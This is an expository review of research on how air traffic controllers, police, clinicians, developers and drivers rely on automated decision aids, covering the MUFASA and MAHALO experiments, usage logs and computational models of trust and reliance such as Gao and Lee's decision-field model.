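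Air traffic controllers have often resisted software that suggests solutions, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reports that several attempts to introduce it failed for this reason. One possible reason for the resistance is that the software searches for a mathematically optimal solution, such as the shortest route, while controllers tend to use rules of thumb. MUFASA, a European research project, investigated whether controllers would accept an aid that resolved conflicts exactly as they did.

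### Controllers offered their own solutions

No such aid existed, so the MUFASA researchers imitated one. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees, first resolved conflicts by hand in simulated scenarios lasting two minutes each. About three weeks later, they worked through the same scenarios with a decision aid. To disguise the repetition, the researchers had rotated the traffic patterns and renamed the points where aircraft entered and left the area.

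Half of the aid's suggestions replayed the controller's own earlier solutions. The rest replayed a colleague's solution, which was also safe but involved a different aircraft or manoeuvre. The controllers believed all the suggestions came from software, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised their own solutions.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
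|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement rating (standard deviations from the controller's average) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Time to accept | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Time to reject | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in acceptance, agreement and overall response time were all statistically significant. Controllers, like the participants in the dot and speed-dating tasks, responded better to an adviser that agreed with them. The laboratory studies, however, tested whether earlier agreement makes people more willing to follow an adviser when it later disagrees. MUFASA mixed replays and colleagues' solutions in the same session, so it shows how controllers respond to a matching suggestion but not whether a run of matches would change how they treat the next mismatch.

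The acceptance rate for colleagues' solutions is better evidence of reliance, because a controller might have chosen a replay of their own earlier solution without any aid. In 57% of the cases with a colleague's solution, controllers accepted it even though it differed from the one they had used before, so they were often willing to take advice. This figure is only roughly comparable to a switch fraction, because nobody asked the controllers, just before the suggestion appeared, what they intended to do.

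The amount of traffic mattered about as much as the source of the solution. Controllers accepted 75% of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the aid's suggestions. Consistent with this, the gap in agreement ratings between replays and colleagues' solutions was smaller in busy traffic (0.33 standard deviations) than in quiet traffic (0.61), though the evidence for this difference is borderline (p = .095).

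The researchers also varied what happened when a controller didn't answer a suggestion within 15 seconds. In one version of the aid, the suggestion lapsed, and in the other it took effect automatically. They detected no difference between the two, which is unsurprising because controllers usually answered within five or six seconds. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about systems that act when a distracted operator fails to respond.

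The preference for replays may only partly reflect a preference for one's own way of working. Westin notes that the geometry of every conflict in the experiment favoured some solutions over others, and a later analysis found that most controllers agree on the basic shape of the solution to such conflicts. A solution chosen because it differed from the controller's own would therefore often have been one that few controllers favoured. Some controllers may have rejected it because of a longer detour, for example, regardless of who had proposed it.

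We also can't tell from the results whether the controllers relied on the aid appropriately. They were told that all of the suggestions were workable and were encouraged to look for solutions they preferred, so a controller who rejected a colleague's solution and turned the other aircraft instead had not made a mistake. An aid that only replays its operator's solutions also can't improve on them, although it may save time or effort.

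### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The researchers were most surprised by how often controllers rejected replays of their own solutions, which was about a quarter of the time. Westin reports 64 rejections out of 256, or 25%. *MUFASA 2*, a project page from TU Delft, the university that ran the follow-up research, reports 61, or 23.8%. The higher figure fits the other published results because accepting 75.0% of the replays and 56.6% of the other suggestions gives the published total of 337 acceptances out of 512.

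People may solve the same conflict differently on different days. Participants in Peters and Scharlau's image-sorting task sometimes changed their answers between sessions even with only two options, and controllers have many more. The MUFASA controllers also always worked by hand in the first session, so some may have learned from it that their original solution was poor.

Suppose inconsistency explains all of the rejections, so that controllers accept every suggestion that matches what they would do now. Suppose they also accept 57% of those that don't match, which is the rate for colleagues' solutions. Acceptance of the replays would then fall to 75% only if about 42% of them matched. That share could be higher if some of the colleagues' solutions also matched, but a substantial number of replays must still have differed from what the controllers now wanted to do.

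In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, resolve the same right-angle conflict four times to measure their consistency. How consistent the controllers appeared depended on how closely the researchers compared the solutions. Ten of the 14 were consistent in all four attempts by at least one of four criteria, such as whether a controller acted on one aircraft or both. They varied much more in the details. Seven always turned an aircraft to the right, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right.

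Westin's later analysis, which included the Irish controllers, also found that controllers were consistent in broad matters, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind the other, but inconsistent in the direction and exact angle of the turn. A replay reproduced all of these details. Inconsistency could explain most of the rejections if controllers cared about the details on the day, but it would explain few if they judged suggestions by the broad approach.

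Another possibility was that controllers distrusted advice from software, or from anyone. To test this, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some suggestions came from another controller and others from automation. In questionnaires, the controllers preferred the human adviser. They showed no such preference when accepting suggestions, partly because they sometimes accepted suggestions they disagreed with. With only five participants, and complete data for four, the test could have detected only a very large bias. It doesn't support the idea that distrust of automation caused the rejections, but it can't rule it out.

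The remaining explanation concerned the original display, which showed the safe headings only for the aircraft's current speed, so a controller had to scroll through other speeds to see the alternatives. Nine trainees used both the original and a richer display that showed the safe options at all speeds together. They understood the richer display better, but it did not change the effect of receiving their own solution, which was small in this group anyway.

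The richer display led the trainees to resolve conflicts with speed changes more often, alone or combined with turns. Their replays came from sessions with the original display, so the replays may no longer have matched what the trainees wanted to do. This makes a personalised aid harder to design, because an operator's own solution depends partly on what the screen makes easy to see. A search coordinator who usually assigns sectors from a paper map might choose differently on a screen that highlights footpaths.

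### Personal, group and optimised suggestions

A successor project, MAHALO, compared three ways of generating suggestions. Westin, Borst and colleagues report the results of simulations in Italy and Sweden in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. The controllers averaged 21 years of experience in Italy and 17 in Sweden, compared with two and a half for the Irish group at Shannon.

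Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand: six scenarios, each presented six times. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and suggested a turn for one aircraft whenever two were in conflict. The suggestions were of three kinds:

- Personal suggestions followed the controller's own earlier solutions.
- Group suggestions came from a neural network trained on the solutions of many controllers.
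- Optimised suggestions came from a program that ignored controllers' preferences and tried to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

The group suggestions address a weakness of MUFASA. Controllers in that experiment may have preferred their own solutions only because most people would have chosen the same ones. If so, they should like the group's solution about as much as their own.

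The researchers had planned to train a separate neural network for each controller, but they did not have enough data. Instead, they based the personal suggestions on patterns in how each controller had resolved the six versions of a scenario. A few controllers were highly consistent, but most varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how far apart they kept the two aircraft, so the personal suggestions for them were guesses at preferences that kept changing.

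#### How many controllers took part?

The project's publications report different numbers of participants. Westin and colleagues give 34. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), a set of design guidelines based on the project, gives 35 in the abstract and 36 in the text. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* (Bonelli, Borst and colleagues) lists 20 for the first simulation and 16 for the second, a total of 36. MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed*, a news item about the final session in Malmö, also gives 16 for the Swedish group.

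The figure of 36 people completing the first session seems right, because it matches the training data. The group network for Italy learned from 720 solutions, which is what 20 controllers would produce by solving 36 conflicts each. The network for Sweden learned from both countries' data, a total of 1,296 solutions, which is what 36 controllers would produce.

Westin and colleagues then excluded two of their 34 participants because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. All of these numbers are consistent if two Italian controllers missed the main experiment and both excluded participants were Swedish. That is an inference from the arithmetic, but the published results cover 32 controllers either way.

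#### Results that point in different directions

In the main experiment, every controller faced two conflicts nine times each. The researchers analysed the two countries separately, which gave four sets of results. After each suggestion, controllers rated how much they agreed with it and how similar it was to what they would have done. They could also adjust the suggested turn, and the researchers measured how much this changed the distance at which the two aircraft would pass each other.

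| Conflict | Agreement ratings | Rated similarity to own solution | Average change to the passing distance, in nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised above personal and group | Optimised above personal and group | Optimised 0.54, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
| Italy, B | No overall difference | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised above group | Personal and optimised above group | Personal 0.70, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
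| Sweden, B | Personal and group above optimised | Personal and group above optimised | Largest for optimised |

Some of the differences in rated similarity were statistically clear only for certain versions of the display, and others were not clear in direct comparisons. Even so, the table does not show a general preference for suggestions based on the controllers' own solutions. In the first Italian conflict, controllers preferred the optimised suggestion. Differences in acceptance were similarly mixed.

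*Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project summary on the European Commission's research site CORDIS, concludes that personalisation affected controllers' responses "but not in a uniform direction". This is fairer than the conclusion of Westin and colleagues, who write that the study demonstrated that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable.

A plausible cause of the reversal between countries is that "optimised" meant different things in the two simulations, because the researchers had given the program different options. In Italy, the program targeted a separation of 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles between the aircraft and made its suggestion 20 seconds into the scenario. In Sweden, it targeted more than 10 nautical miles and made its suggestion at least 96 seconds in, later than most controllers would have acted.

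Agreement ratings did follow rated similarity in all three conflicts where the ratings differed. The Italian controllers who preferred the optimised suggestion also thought it was closer than the supposedly personal one to what they would have done. Controllers may have liked suggestions that resembled their own preferences, and the researchers may sometimes have reconstructed those preferences poorly. But controllers gave both ratings at the same time, after seeing the suggestion, so a controller who found a suggestion sensible could easily have concluded that they would have thought of it too.

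A better test would use a preference measured beforehand, so Westin and colleagues split each country's controllers by how far their usual passing distance was from the distance the optimised suggestion aimed for. Those whose usual distance was closer tended to respond better. In the second Italian conflict, when the display gave the most information, the typical controller in this half left the suggested distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.6 nautical miles.

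This pattern is only suggestive. Seven measures, three displays and four conflicts allowed up to 84 comparisons between the halves. Eleven reached the usual threshold for significance, when chance alone would produce about four, and one of the eleven went in the opposite direction. The groups were also small, with nine people per half in Italy and seven in Sweden.

One of the three displays showed only the suggested heading, another added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third also explained the solution in text, including the intended passing distance. More information did not make controllers more receptive overall. In the second Italian conflict, it raised agreement with group suggestions and lowered agreement with personal and optimised ones. Westin and colleagues think the extra detail helped controllers compare a suggestion with their own preference, and so notice a mismatch.

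Bonelli and colleagues reported early on that controllers in the first simulation rarely rejected a suggestion outright. This is weak evidence that they were willing to accept advice, because the Italian version of the simulator had no reject button. Controllers could change the suggested turn or replace it with a change of altitude, but they could not move the other aircraft instead, an option the researchers added for the Swedish version.

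Even a well-fitted personal suggestion could not have suited every controller. According to the CORDIS summary, the aid always moved only one aircraft, whereas some controllers prefer to turn both slightly, as four of the 14 Swedish controllers in the consistency study had done. The summary also warns that such suggestions may steer controllers towards one way of working, and that checking a suggestion against their own plan gives them an extra task. In another CORDIS article, *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, the project's controllers appear open to using the system but reluctant to act on its solutions without inspecting them first.

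Cocchioni and colleagues found no added benefit in suggestions shaped by the group's preferences. They advise against an aid that only imitates the controller, whose habits may be inefficient. They recommend that an aid look for the best solution, adjust it to the individual where this does no harm, and explain any departure from what the controller would prefer. MAHALO did not test this compromise, so the recommendation rests on the researchers' judgement.

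### Police officers and psychologists

Police officers also trusted and followed a system more when it confirmed their judgement. In *"Just Like I Thought"*, Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested Dutch officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Some received recommendations that fitted their intuitive professional judgement, and others received recommendations that went against it. Explaining the recommendations made no detectable difference to the officers' trust.

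Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers do not follow such systems blindly. They argue that officers who reject advice that conflicts with their experience can catch the system's errors. They also argue that if officers' intuitions are biased, a fairer system is unlikely to correct those biases, because officers will follow its advice mainly when they already agree with it.

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, report a similar result for psychologists and AI recommendations on triage, the decision about what kind of care someone needs and how urgently. The psychologists trusted a recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their own expert judgement.

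Neither result shows that professionals are being unreasonable. Competent professionals have good reason to trust a suggestion more when it matches their own choice, unless the aid shares their errors. To demonstrate bias, a researcher would have to show that the difference in trust is larger than the professional's own accuracy justifies, or that it persists when the advice only repeats information the professional already had.

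Experts also have more reason than novices to keep their first choice, because it is more likely to be right. The same low switch fraction could therefore reflect good judgement in a psychologist but under-reliance in a student, and comparing the two groups on acceptance alone would not reveal the difference.

### Records from systems in use

Experiments with professionals are small and artificial, whereas systems in everyday use produce records of thousands or millions of decisions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis by Anthropic, reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

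Anthropic attributes both trends to users shifting from approving requests to supervising the agent as they gain experience, but other explanations also fit. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes. People who got poor results may also have stopped using the agent before they became experienced, in which case those who remained would have been more willing to delegate from the start.

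The records also can't show whether users interrupted at the right times. Some interruptions stop a mistake, but others happen because the user has remembered a missing detail or changed their mind. A log of approvals is no easier to interpret, because careful approvals look the same in it as cursory ones, which most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey admitted to giving.

Suppose two developers each receive 100 requests from an agent, approve 95 and reject five. The first developer's agent proposed five harmful commands, and the developer rejected all five. The second developer's agent proposed ten harmful commands, and the developer approved all ten and rejected five harmless ones. Both developers have an approval rate of 95%, but the first made no mistakes and the second made fifteen.

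Hospitals have encountered this problem with software that warns doctors about prescriptions. Karen Nanji, Sarah Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined more than 150,000 of these alerts and found that prescribers had overridden about half of them. The researchers then reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged that, on average, just over half were appropriate.

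The override rate was a poor guide, as the results for two kinds of alert show. Prescribers overrode 77% of the alerts about a patient's allergies and 78% of those recommending a change because of poor kidney function. On review, 92% of the overridden allergy alerts had been safe to override, but only 12% of the overridden kidney alerts had been. A hospital that looked only at the override rates would have seen almost no difference between the two. It might have tried to make prescribers heed more allergy alerts, when it would have been better to issue fewer, and given the kidney alerts no special attention.

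Even this review covers only part of reliance, because it examined overrides and could therefore identify good advice that doctors had rejected but not bad advice that they had accepted. To measure both, reviewers would also need a sample of accepted alerts and a record of what the doctor had intended. The prescription that triggered an alert is a reasonable record of that intention, which makes reliance easier to measure here than with a coding agent whose user never had a plan for the next command.

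The right answer is harder to determine because the operator's decision affects what anyone can observe afterwards. If a doctor follows an alert and withholds a drug, nobody learns whether the patient would have reacted badly to it. If a developer rejects a command, it never runs, so nobody sees its effects. Logged outcomes therefore tend to cover only the options that operators chose.

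## How do models turn perceived capability into a decision to rely?

Researchers write reliance models to predict whether an operator will rely on a system, which designers need to know if they want an aid to adapt to its operator. Many of these models compare the operator's opinion of the system with their opinion of themselves. The models differ in how those opinions form, how fast they change and how they lead to an action.

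In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) proposed a model that researchers still use as a point of comparison. It builds on decision field theory, a mathematical account of deliberation that Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. In that theory, a person choosing between two options thinks about one possible outcome, then another, and each thought shifts a running preference towards one of the options. The person decides when the preference crosses a threshold. For example, a search coordinator choosing between two sectors might think of the witness who saw someone near the stream, then of the missing footbridge, until one sector seems clearly better.

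The original theory covers a single decision, but someone supervising a machine makes the same decision repeatedly, and each choice affects what they see next. An operator who switches to manual control learns about their own skill but may stop learning about the machine's. Gao and Lee extended the theory to include this feedback. In their model, the operator chooses between automatic and manual control, as in the pasteurisation plant, rather than between their own first choice and a suggestion.

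### From belief to action

At each time step, the modelled operator updates a belief about how capable the automation is, which is its perceived capability. If the operator can see how the automation is performing, the belief closes a fixed fraction of the gap between itself and the truth:

new belief = old belief + (true capability − old belief) ÷ b₁

If the operator can't see this, the belief drifts back towards their initial opinion:

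new belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) ÷ b₀

The operator updates a belief about their own manual capability in the same way. Trust and self-confidence are running averages of the two beliefs, and the preference for automation is the difference between them:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × belief about the automation + noise

new self-confidence = (1 − s) × old self-confidence + s × belief about own capability + noise

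preference = trust − self-confidence

An operator who is using the automation takes over when the preference falls below −θ, and one in manual control hands control back when it rises above +θ. Between these two values, the operator stays in the current mode.

The model has six parameters:

| Parameter | What it represents | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ (at least 1) | How well the display conveys performance | Beliefs follow the true capability more slowly |
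| b₀ (at least 1) | How long experience lasts once performance is out of sight | Beliefs return to the initial opinion more slowly |
| s (0 to 1) | Weight of the current belief in trust and self-confidence | Less inertia |
| σ² | Variance of the noise, which stands for other influences such as wandering attention | More erratic choices |
| θ | Reliance threshold | Later and rarer switches |
| z | Initial trust minus initial self-confidence | Stronger initial bias towards automation |

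Gao and Lee call b₁ the transparency of the interface, although a higher value means a less transparent one.

### Taking over from failing automation

Suppose the automation has a capability of 1 and the operator a capability of 0.8. The operator knows both figures and has left the automation on. A fault then cuts the automation's capability to 0.4. Beliefs move halfway to the truth at each step (b₁ = 2), s is 0.5, the threshold is 0.27, and the noise is zero. Self-confidence stays at 0.8.

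| Step | Belief about the automation | Trust | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.51 | −0.29 |

The operator takes over at the fourth step, when the preference drops below −0.27, although manual control had been the better choice since the fault began. Two steps of the delay come from the gradual updating of belief and trust, because the preference doesn't turn negative until the second step, and the threshold adds the other two.

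Slow beliefs and slow trust have the same effect here. One operator's beliefs become accurate immediately, but their trust moves only halfway towards those beliefs at each step. Another operator trusts according to their current beliefs, which move halfway towards the truth at each step. Both take over at the third step, and their preferences match at every step. A researcher who recorded only when they took over couldn't tell which operator was slow to notice the fault and which was slow to lose trust.

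If someone repairs the automation as soon as the operator has taken over, the preference climbs back towards 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 but never reaches 0.27, so the operator stays in manual control for good. Before the fault, the same preference of 0.2 was enough to keep the automation on. The threshold therefore keeps operators doing what they are already doing unless the difference in capability is large. In the two-option task, where the aid is right 80% of the time and the operator 70%, the preference would settle at 0.1, and operators would continue to follow or ignore the aid as they had from the start.

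Noise makes such habits less permanent. If trust and self-confidence each receive random shocks with a standard deviation of 0.1, the preference of the operator whose automation was repaired will eventually fluctuate around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.16. It will be above 0.27 about a third of the time, so the operator will soon try the automation again.

### When performance is out of sight

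Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose performance is always visible from automation whose performance is visible only while it is in use. For example, an air traffic controller can see how well a radar is working without acting on what it shows, but someone using a photocopier has to let it sort some pages to find out whether it sorts them correctly.

The difference matters most after a repair. In the example, the operator's belief about the automation was 0.44 when they took over. If they can still watch the repaired automation, their belief passes 0.8, their own capability, within two steps. If they can't, and b₀ is 50, as in Gao and Lee, their belief reaches only 0.54 after ten steps and takes 52 steps to pass 0.8. The operator gets no new evidence during this slow recovery, and their belief is only drifting back to an initial opinion that happened to be favourable. Without watching,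 a sceptic whose initial belief was 0.5 would never get past 0.5. Setting b₀ to 1 would make operators forget a fault as soon as they stopped watching.

Gao and Lee found the same contrast when they simulated faults that come and go. The simulated operators went back to visible automation more readily than to hidden automation. Gao and Lee suggest this could explain why trust recovered quickly after faults in some experiments but not in others. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't run an experiment that compared the two kinds of automation directly.

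With some decision aids, operators can find out whether a suggestion was right even after rejecting it. This happens in a two-option task with feedback, but a search coordinator who rejects a suggested sector usually does not find out.

Gao and Lee's equation also treats capability as something the operator can observe gradually, but each suggestion from an aid is either right or wrong. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* models in two ways how people learn from such outcomes. In the delta rule, belief moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after a right answer and towards 0 after a wrong one. In the Bayesian version, belief depends on the total counts of right and wrong answers and on what the person expected beforehand, so each new answer matters less as the record grows.

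These rules can give very different results. If an operator believes that an aid is right 80% of the time, a delta rule that moves halfway cuts that belief to 40% after a single error. A Bayesian who began with no particular expectation and has seen 80 right answers out of 100 would go only from 79.4% to 78.6%. But this Bayesian assumes that the aid's reliability never changes, and so would be very slow to notice a new fault. A modeller who applies Gao and Lee's equations to a decision aid therefore has to choose b₁ with care, since a value that suits a visible pump could make the modelled operators far too sensitive to one bad suggestion.

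### Fitting the model to a simulated plant

Gao and Lee compared their model with data that See had collected from 24 people running the simulated pasteurisation plant. Some participants heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. On each of two days, all participants completed six four-minute trials without faults and then ten in which faults grew steadily worse. The faults affected automatic control on one day and manual control on the other. The two kinds of sound and the two orders of faults gave four conditions.

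Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 trials for each condition. They compared the simulation with the data on how many operators used automatic control for none, part or all of a trial. The model explained 74%, 77%, 77% and 79% of the variance.

These figures measure how well the model describes the data, not how well it would predict new data. Gao and Lee took s = 0.5 from an earlier study of a similar task, but they chose other values partly by trying alternatives and checking the fit to the same results. They also report what happened when they changed one parameter at a time in the condition with the best fit:

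| Setting | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Chosen values | 79% |
| Beliefs match the truth at once (b₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Beliefs hardly respond to the truth (b₁ = 100) | 35% |
| Trust and self-confidence match beliefs at once (s = 1) | 77% |
| Trust and self-confidence ignore beliefs (s = 0) | 38% |
| No noise | 48% |
| No threshold | 6% |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 4% |
| Strong initial bias towards manual control (z = −0.8) | 75% |
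| Strong initial bias towards automation (z = 0.8) | 29% |

The threshold matters most. Participants nearly always spent a whole trial in one mode, but without a threshold the simulated operators switched back and forth within each trial. Inertia matters much less. Removing it from trust worsened the fit by two percentage points, and removing it from beliefs slightly improved the fit. Gao and Lee rejected b₁ = 1 because the plant's display was not perfectly transparent. That is reasonable, but it means the reliance data are weak evidence for this part of the model.

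The last two rows show the effect of hidden performance. Each trial began in automatic control, so the simulated operators could always see how the automation was doing, and if they underrated it, they soon corrected their opinion. They could see their own manual performance only after taking over, so if they underrated themselves, they could go on doing so.

Gao and Lee also compared the model's trust and self-confidence scores with participants' ratings. Correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for trust and from 0.47 to 0.86 for self-confidence. Gao and Lee attribute much of the mismatch behind the lowest correlation, 0.47, to one participant, whose self-confidence fell sharply when the fault began.

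The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.1 for participants who heard the meaningful sound, but the formula for the threshold produces 0.27 only if 0.1 is the standard deviation, meaning a variance of 0.01. Anyone reproducing the simulation should check which value to use.

### Trust and self-confidence as hidden states

If reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence, people with high trust and low self-confidence should rely on automation the most. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, questioned this prediction. In their online game, 340 people steered a penguin around obstacles for ten rounds. Before each round, they chose whether to turn on an "automation assistant", which actually only changed how strongly their mouse movements affected the steering.

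The model places each player in one of four hidden states, which combine high or low trust with high or low self-confidence. Players move between states with probabilities that depend on the assistant's setting and on whether they have just got faster or slower and hit more or fewer obstacles. Trust and self-confidence can therefore influence each other, as they can't in Gao and Lee's equations. Each state also has its own probability of turning the assistant on:

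| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | 50% | 89% |

Trust makes a large difference among confident players and none among unconfident ones. A simple subtraction can't produce this pattern.

However, "trust" in this table may not mean exactly what players meant by it. The researchers fitted the model to players' choices and self-confidence ratings, but not their trust ratings, and then named the trust states by assuming that people who trust more rely more. That assumption can't distinguish the two trust states when self-confidence is low, because they lead to almost the same behaviour. The table also conflicts with players' own ratings, since those who reported high trust turned the assistant on more often.

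Williams and colleagues scored the model by how well it separated the rounds in which players turned the assistant on from those in which they didn't. The model scored 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for a rule that subtracts reported self-confidence from reported trust. The model has an advantage in this comparison because its 152 parameters were fitted to the same players' choices, whereas the rule has no parameters.

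The researchers also fitted the model to half of the data and tested it on the other half. The average log-likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes the observed data, was only about 3% worse on half of the data than half of the value from fitting and testing on everyone. This suggests that any overfitting was modest. The log-likelihood also varied by only 1.1% between splits, which the researchers take as a sign that the model was not overfitting, but stability between splits doesn't show that.

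### Learning from each answer

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, also used hidden states, but left out self-confidence. They gave 245 people 20 short profiles and asked them to judge whether the person described in each earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw an AI's answer with each profile and learned the right answer after each decision. The AI was right 15 times. A mistake cost one group half as much as a right answer earned, and cost the other group twice as much.

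The model has three parts. The first estimates a person's initial level of trust from their background and the first profile. The second gives the probability of moving between three trust levels, depending on the current profile, the stakes and the result of the previous case. The third gives the probability of accepting the AI's answer at each trust level, which can also depend directly on the profile and the previous result.

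Li and colleagues fitted the model to four fifths of the participants and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on everyone. It predicted individual decisions better than three general-purpose machine-learning methods, a model in which people weigh the expected gains and losses of accepting, and a model that updates trust by a fixed equation. Removing the previous result from either the second or the third part of the model made predictions noticeably worse, while removing the profile and the stakes mattered less.

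According to the fitted model, people at the high trust level were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there after accepting a right answer from the AI than after accepting a wrong one. When they rejected the AI's answer, the difference between right and wrong answers was only one point. The same pattern would be expected if people could see the AI's performance only when they relied on it, but these people saw the result even after rejecting the answer and hardly reacted to it.

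Other transitions are harder to explain. People at the low trust level were 19 points more likely to stay there after accepting a right answer than after accepting a wrong one. We would expect the opposite if the levels measured trust. Li and colleagues labelled the three levels by how often people at each one accepted the AI's answers, so calling them trust is an interpretation, although they evidently help to predict behaviour.

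Participants also gave no answer of their own before seeing the AI's, so some of what the model predicts is coincidental agreement.

### Inferring a choice that nobody recorded

*AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that separates coincidental agreement from reliance. In the main experiment, 60 people sorted blurry photographs into 16 categories. They saw an AI's suggestion together with the photograph in some blocks of trials and had no help in the others.

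From the trials without help, the model estimates each person's ability and each photograph's difficulty. These estimates give the probability p that the person would have sorted a photograph correctly alone. If the AI's suggestion is right and the person would switch to it with probability w after a disagreement, then

P(final answer is right) = p + (1 − p) × w

Suppose people working alone would get 70% of a set of cases right, but get 88% right when they see a correct suggestion for each case. The suggestions could change the outcome only in the 30% of cases people would have got wrong, and they did so in 18% of all cases. The switching probability is therefore 0.18 ÷ 0.30, or 60%, well below the agreement fraction of 88%.

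The model estimates a separate switching probability for each combination of the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall accuracy. People switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate overall. To check these inferences, Tejeda and colleagues asked another 75 people to answer before seeing the suggestion, so that every switch was visible. The observed pattern was similar to the inferred one, though the probabilities differed somewhat. The model also reproduced the main trends in trials left out of the fitting, but it underestimated how much the AI improved people's accuracy.

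They conclude that people used the AI very effectively, because the average participant's switching probabilities would score higher than 87% to 97% of randomly drawn sets of probabilities, depending on the AI. This is an easy standard to beat, since the random sets include strategies like following the AI mainly when it is unsure.

Researchers could use this approach on experiments and logs that contain no initial choices, but only if they also have comparable decisions made without help. Radiologists read some scans alone, so a researcher could get such decisions from them. Getting them from developers who approve a coding agent's commands would be much harder, unless the researcher asked the developers to choose similar commands themselves. The model also treats switching probabilities as fixed, so it measures an operator's present strategy without explaining how the operator arrived at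 it.

### Memories instead of running averages

An operator may decide whether to rely on a system by remembering what happened in similar situations, without keeping a running estimate of the system's capability. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) modelled this in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* using ACT-R, a general computer model of human thought and memory.

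Participants searched for a target in an aerial image with the help of an arrow. They could get the arrow from an automated assistant, which supplied it at once but was right only 70% of the time, or from a human "Commander", who was always right but took five seconds. Before choosing, they saw how old the assistant's data were, how many sensors had detected the target, or both.

The model stores each trial as a memory of the situation, the choice and the result. On a new trial, it retrieves memories of similar situations, blends their search times into an expected time for each helper, and picks the helper with the shorter expected time. Recent and frequently repeated experiences are easier to retrieve. In the retrieval formula, an experience that is ten time units old contributes about a third as much as one that is one unit old. In Gao and Lee's belief equation with b₁ = 2, it would contribute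 about one five-hundredth as much, so early impressions can last much longer in a memory-based model.

The researchers left all the parameters at ACT-R's standard values. The model's general estimate of the assistant's reliability was between 77% and 81%, depending on the information displayed. The 16 human participants gave average ratings between 74% and 82%. Both ranges were above the true figure of 70%.

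The match is less impressive than it seems, because the team had developed the model with the same 16 people's data. Although the researchers didn't adjust the parameters, they still chose what each memory would contain and gave the model three invented memories to start with.

Lebiere and colleagues then simulated an attacker making the assistant fail more often. When they spread the extra failures over the whole session and showed only one kind of information, the model chose the Commander in 40% of trials. When they concentrated the same number of failures in the first third, the figure rose to 49%. They did not test this prediction on people. Such a test would be useful because a model in which old experience fades quickly should predict that early failures lose most of their influence by the end of the session.

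### Trust, risk and workload at the wheel

*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) leaves out self-confidence but adds perceived accident risk and mental workload. Sixteen people drove a simulated car that could steer and control its speed by itself, on a route that roadworks made more difficult in places. At intersections, the drivers rated their trust in the automation, the risk of an accident and their mental workload.

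In the model, trust, perceived risk and workload each follow a simple equation in which the next value depends on the current value and on whether there are roadworks. A driver uses the automation if trust is above one threshold, or perceived risk is below another, or workload is above a third. An overloaded driver may therefore leave the automation on despite distrusting it. Each rating has only one threshold, so a driver hands over and takes back control at the same point. The model therefore lacks the gap between those points that made Gao and Lee's operators persist in one mode.

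Jeevanandam and Jain estimated the model's 12 parameters separately for each driver. They counted a fit as good if each predicted rating was within 10 points of the actual rating on a 100-point scale and the model correctly predicted whether the automation was on more than 80% of the time. The fits for several of the 16 drivers met this standard. Trust, perceived risk or both explained most drivers' behaviour. Workload mattered for only one driver, perhaps because the drivers had no other task.

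An accuracy of 80% can be easy to reach. If a driver leaves the automation on for 90% of the journey, a model that always predicts "on" will be right 90% of the time. The researchers also fitted and tested each model on the same complete recorded drive, so the results don't show whether it could predict the driver's choices on the next drive.

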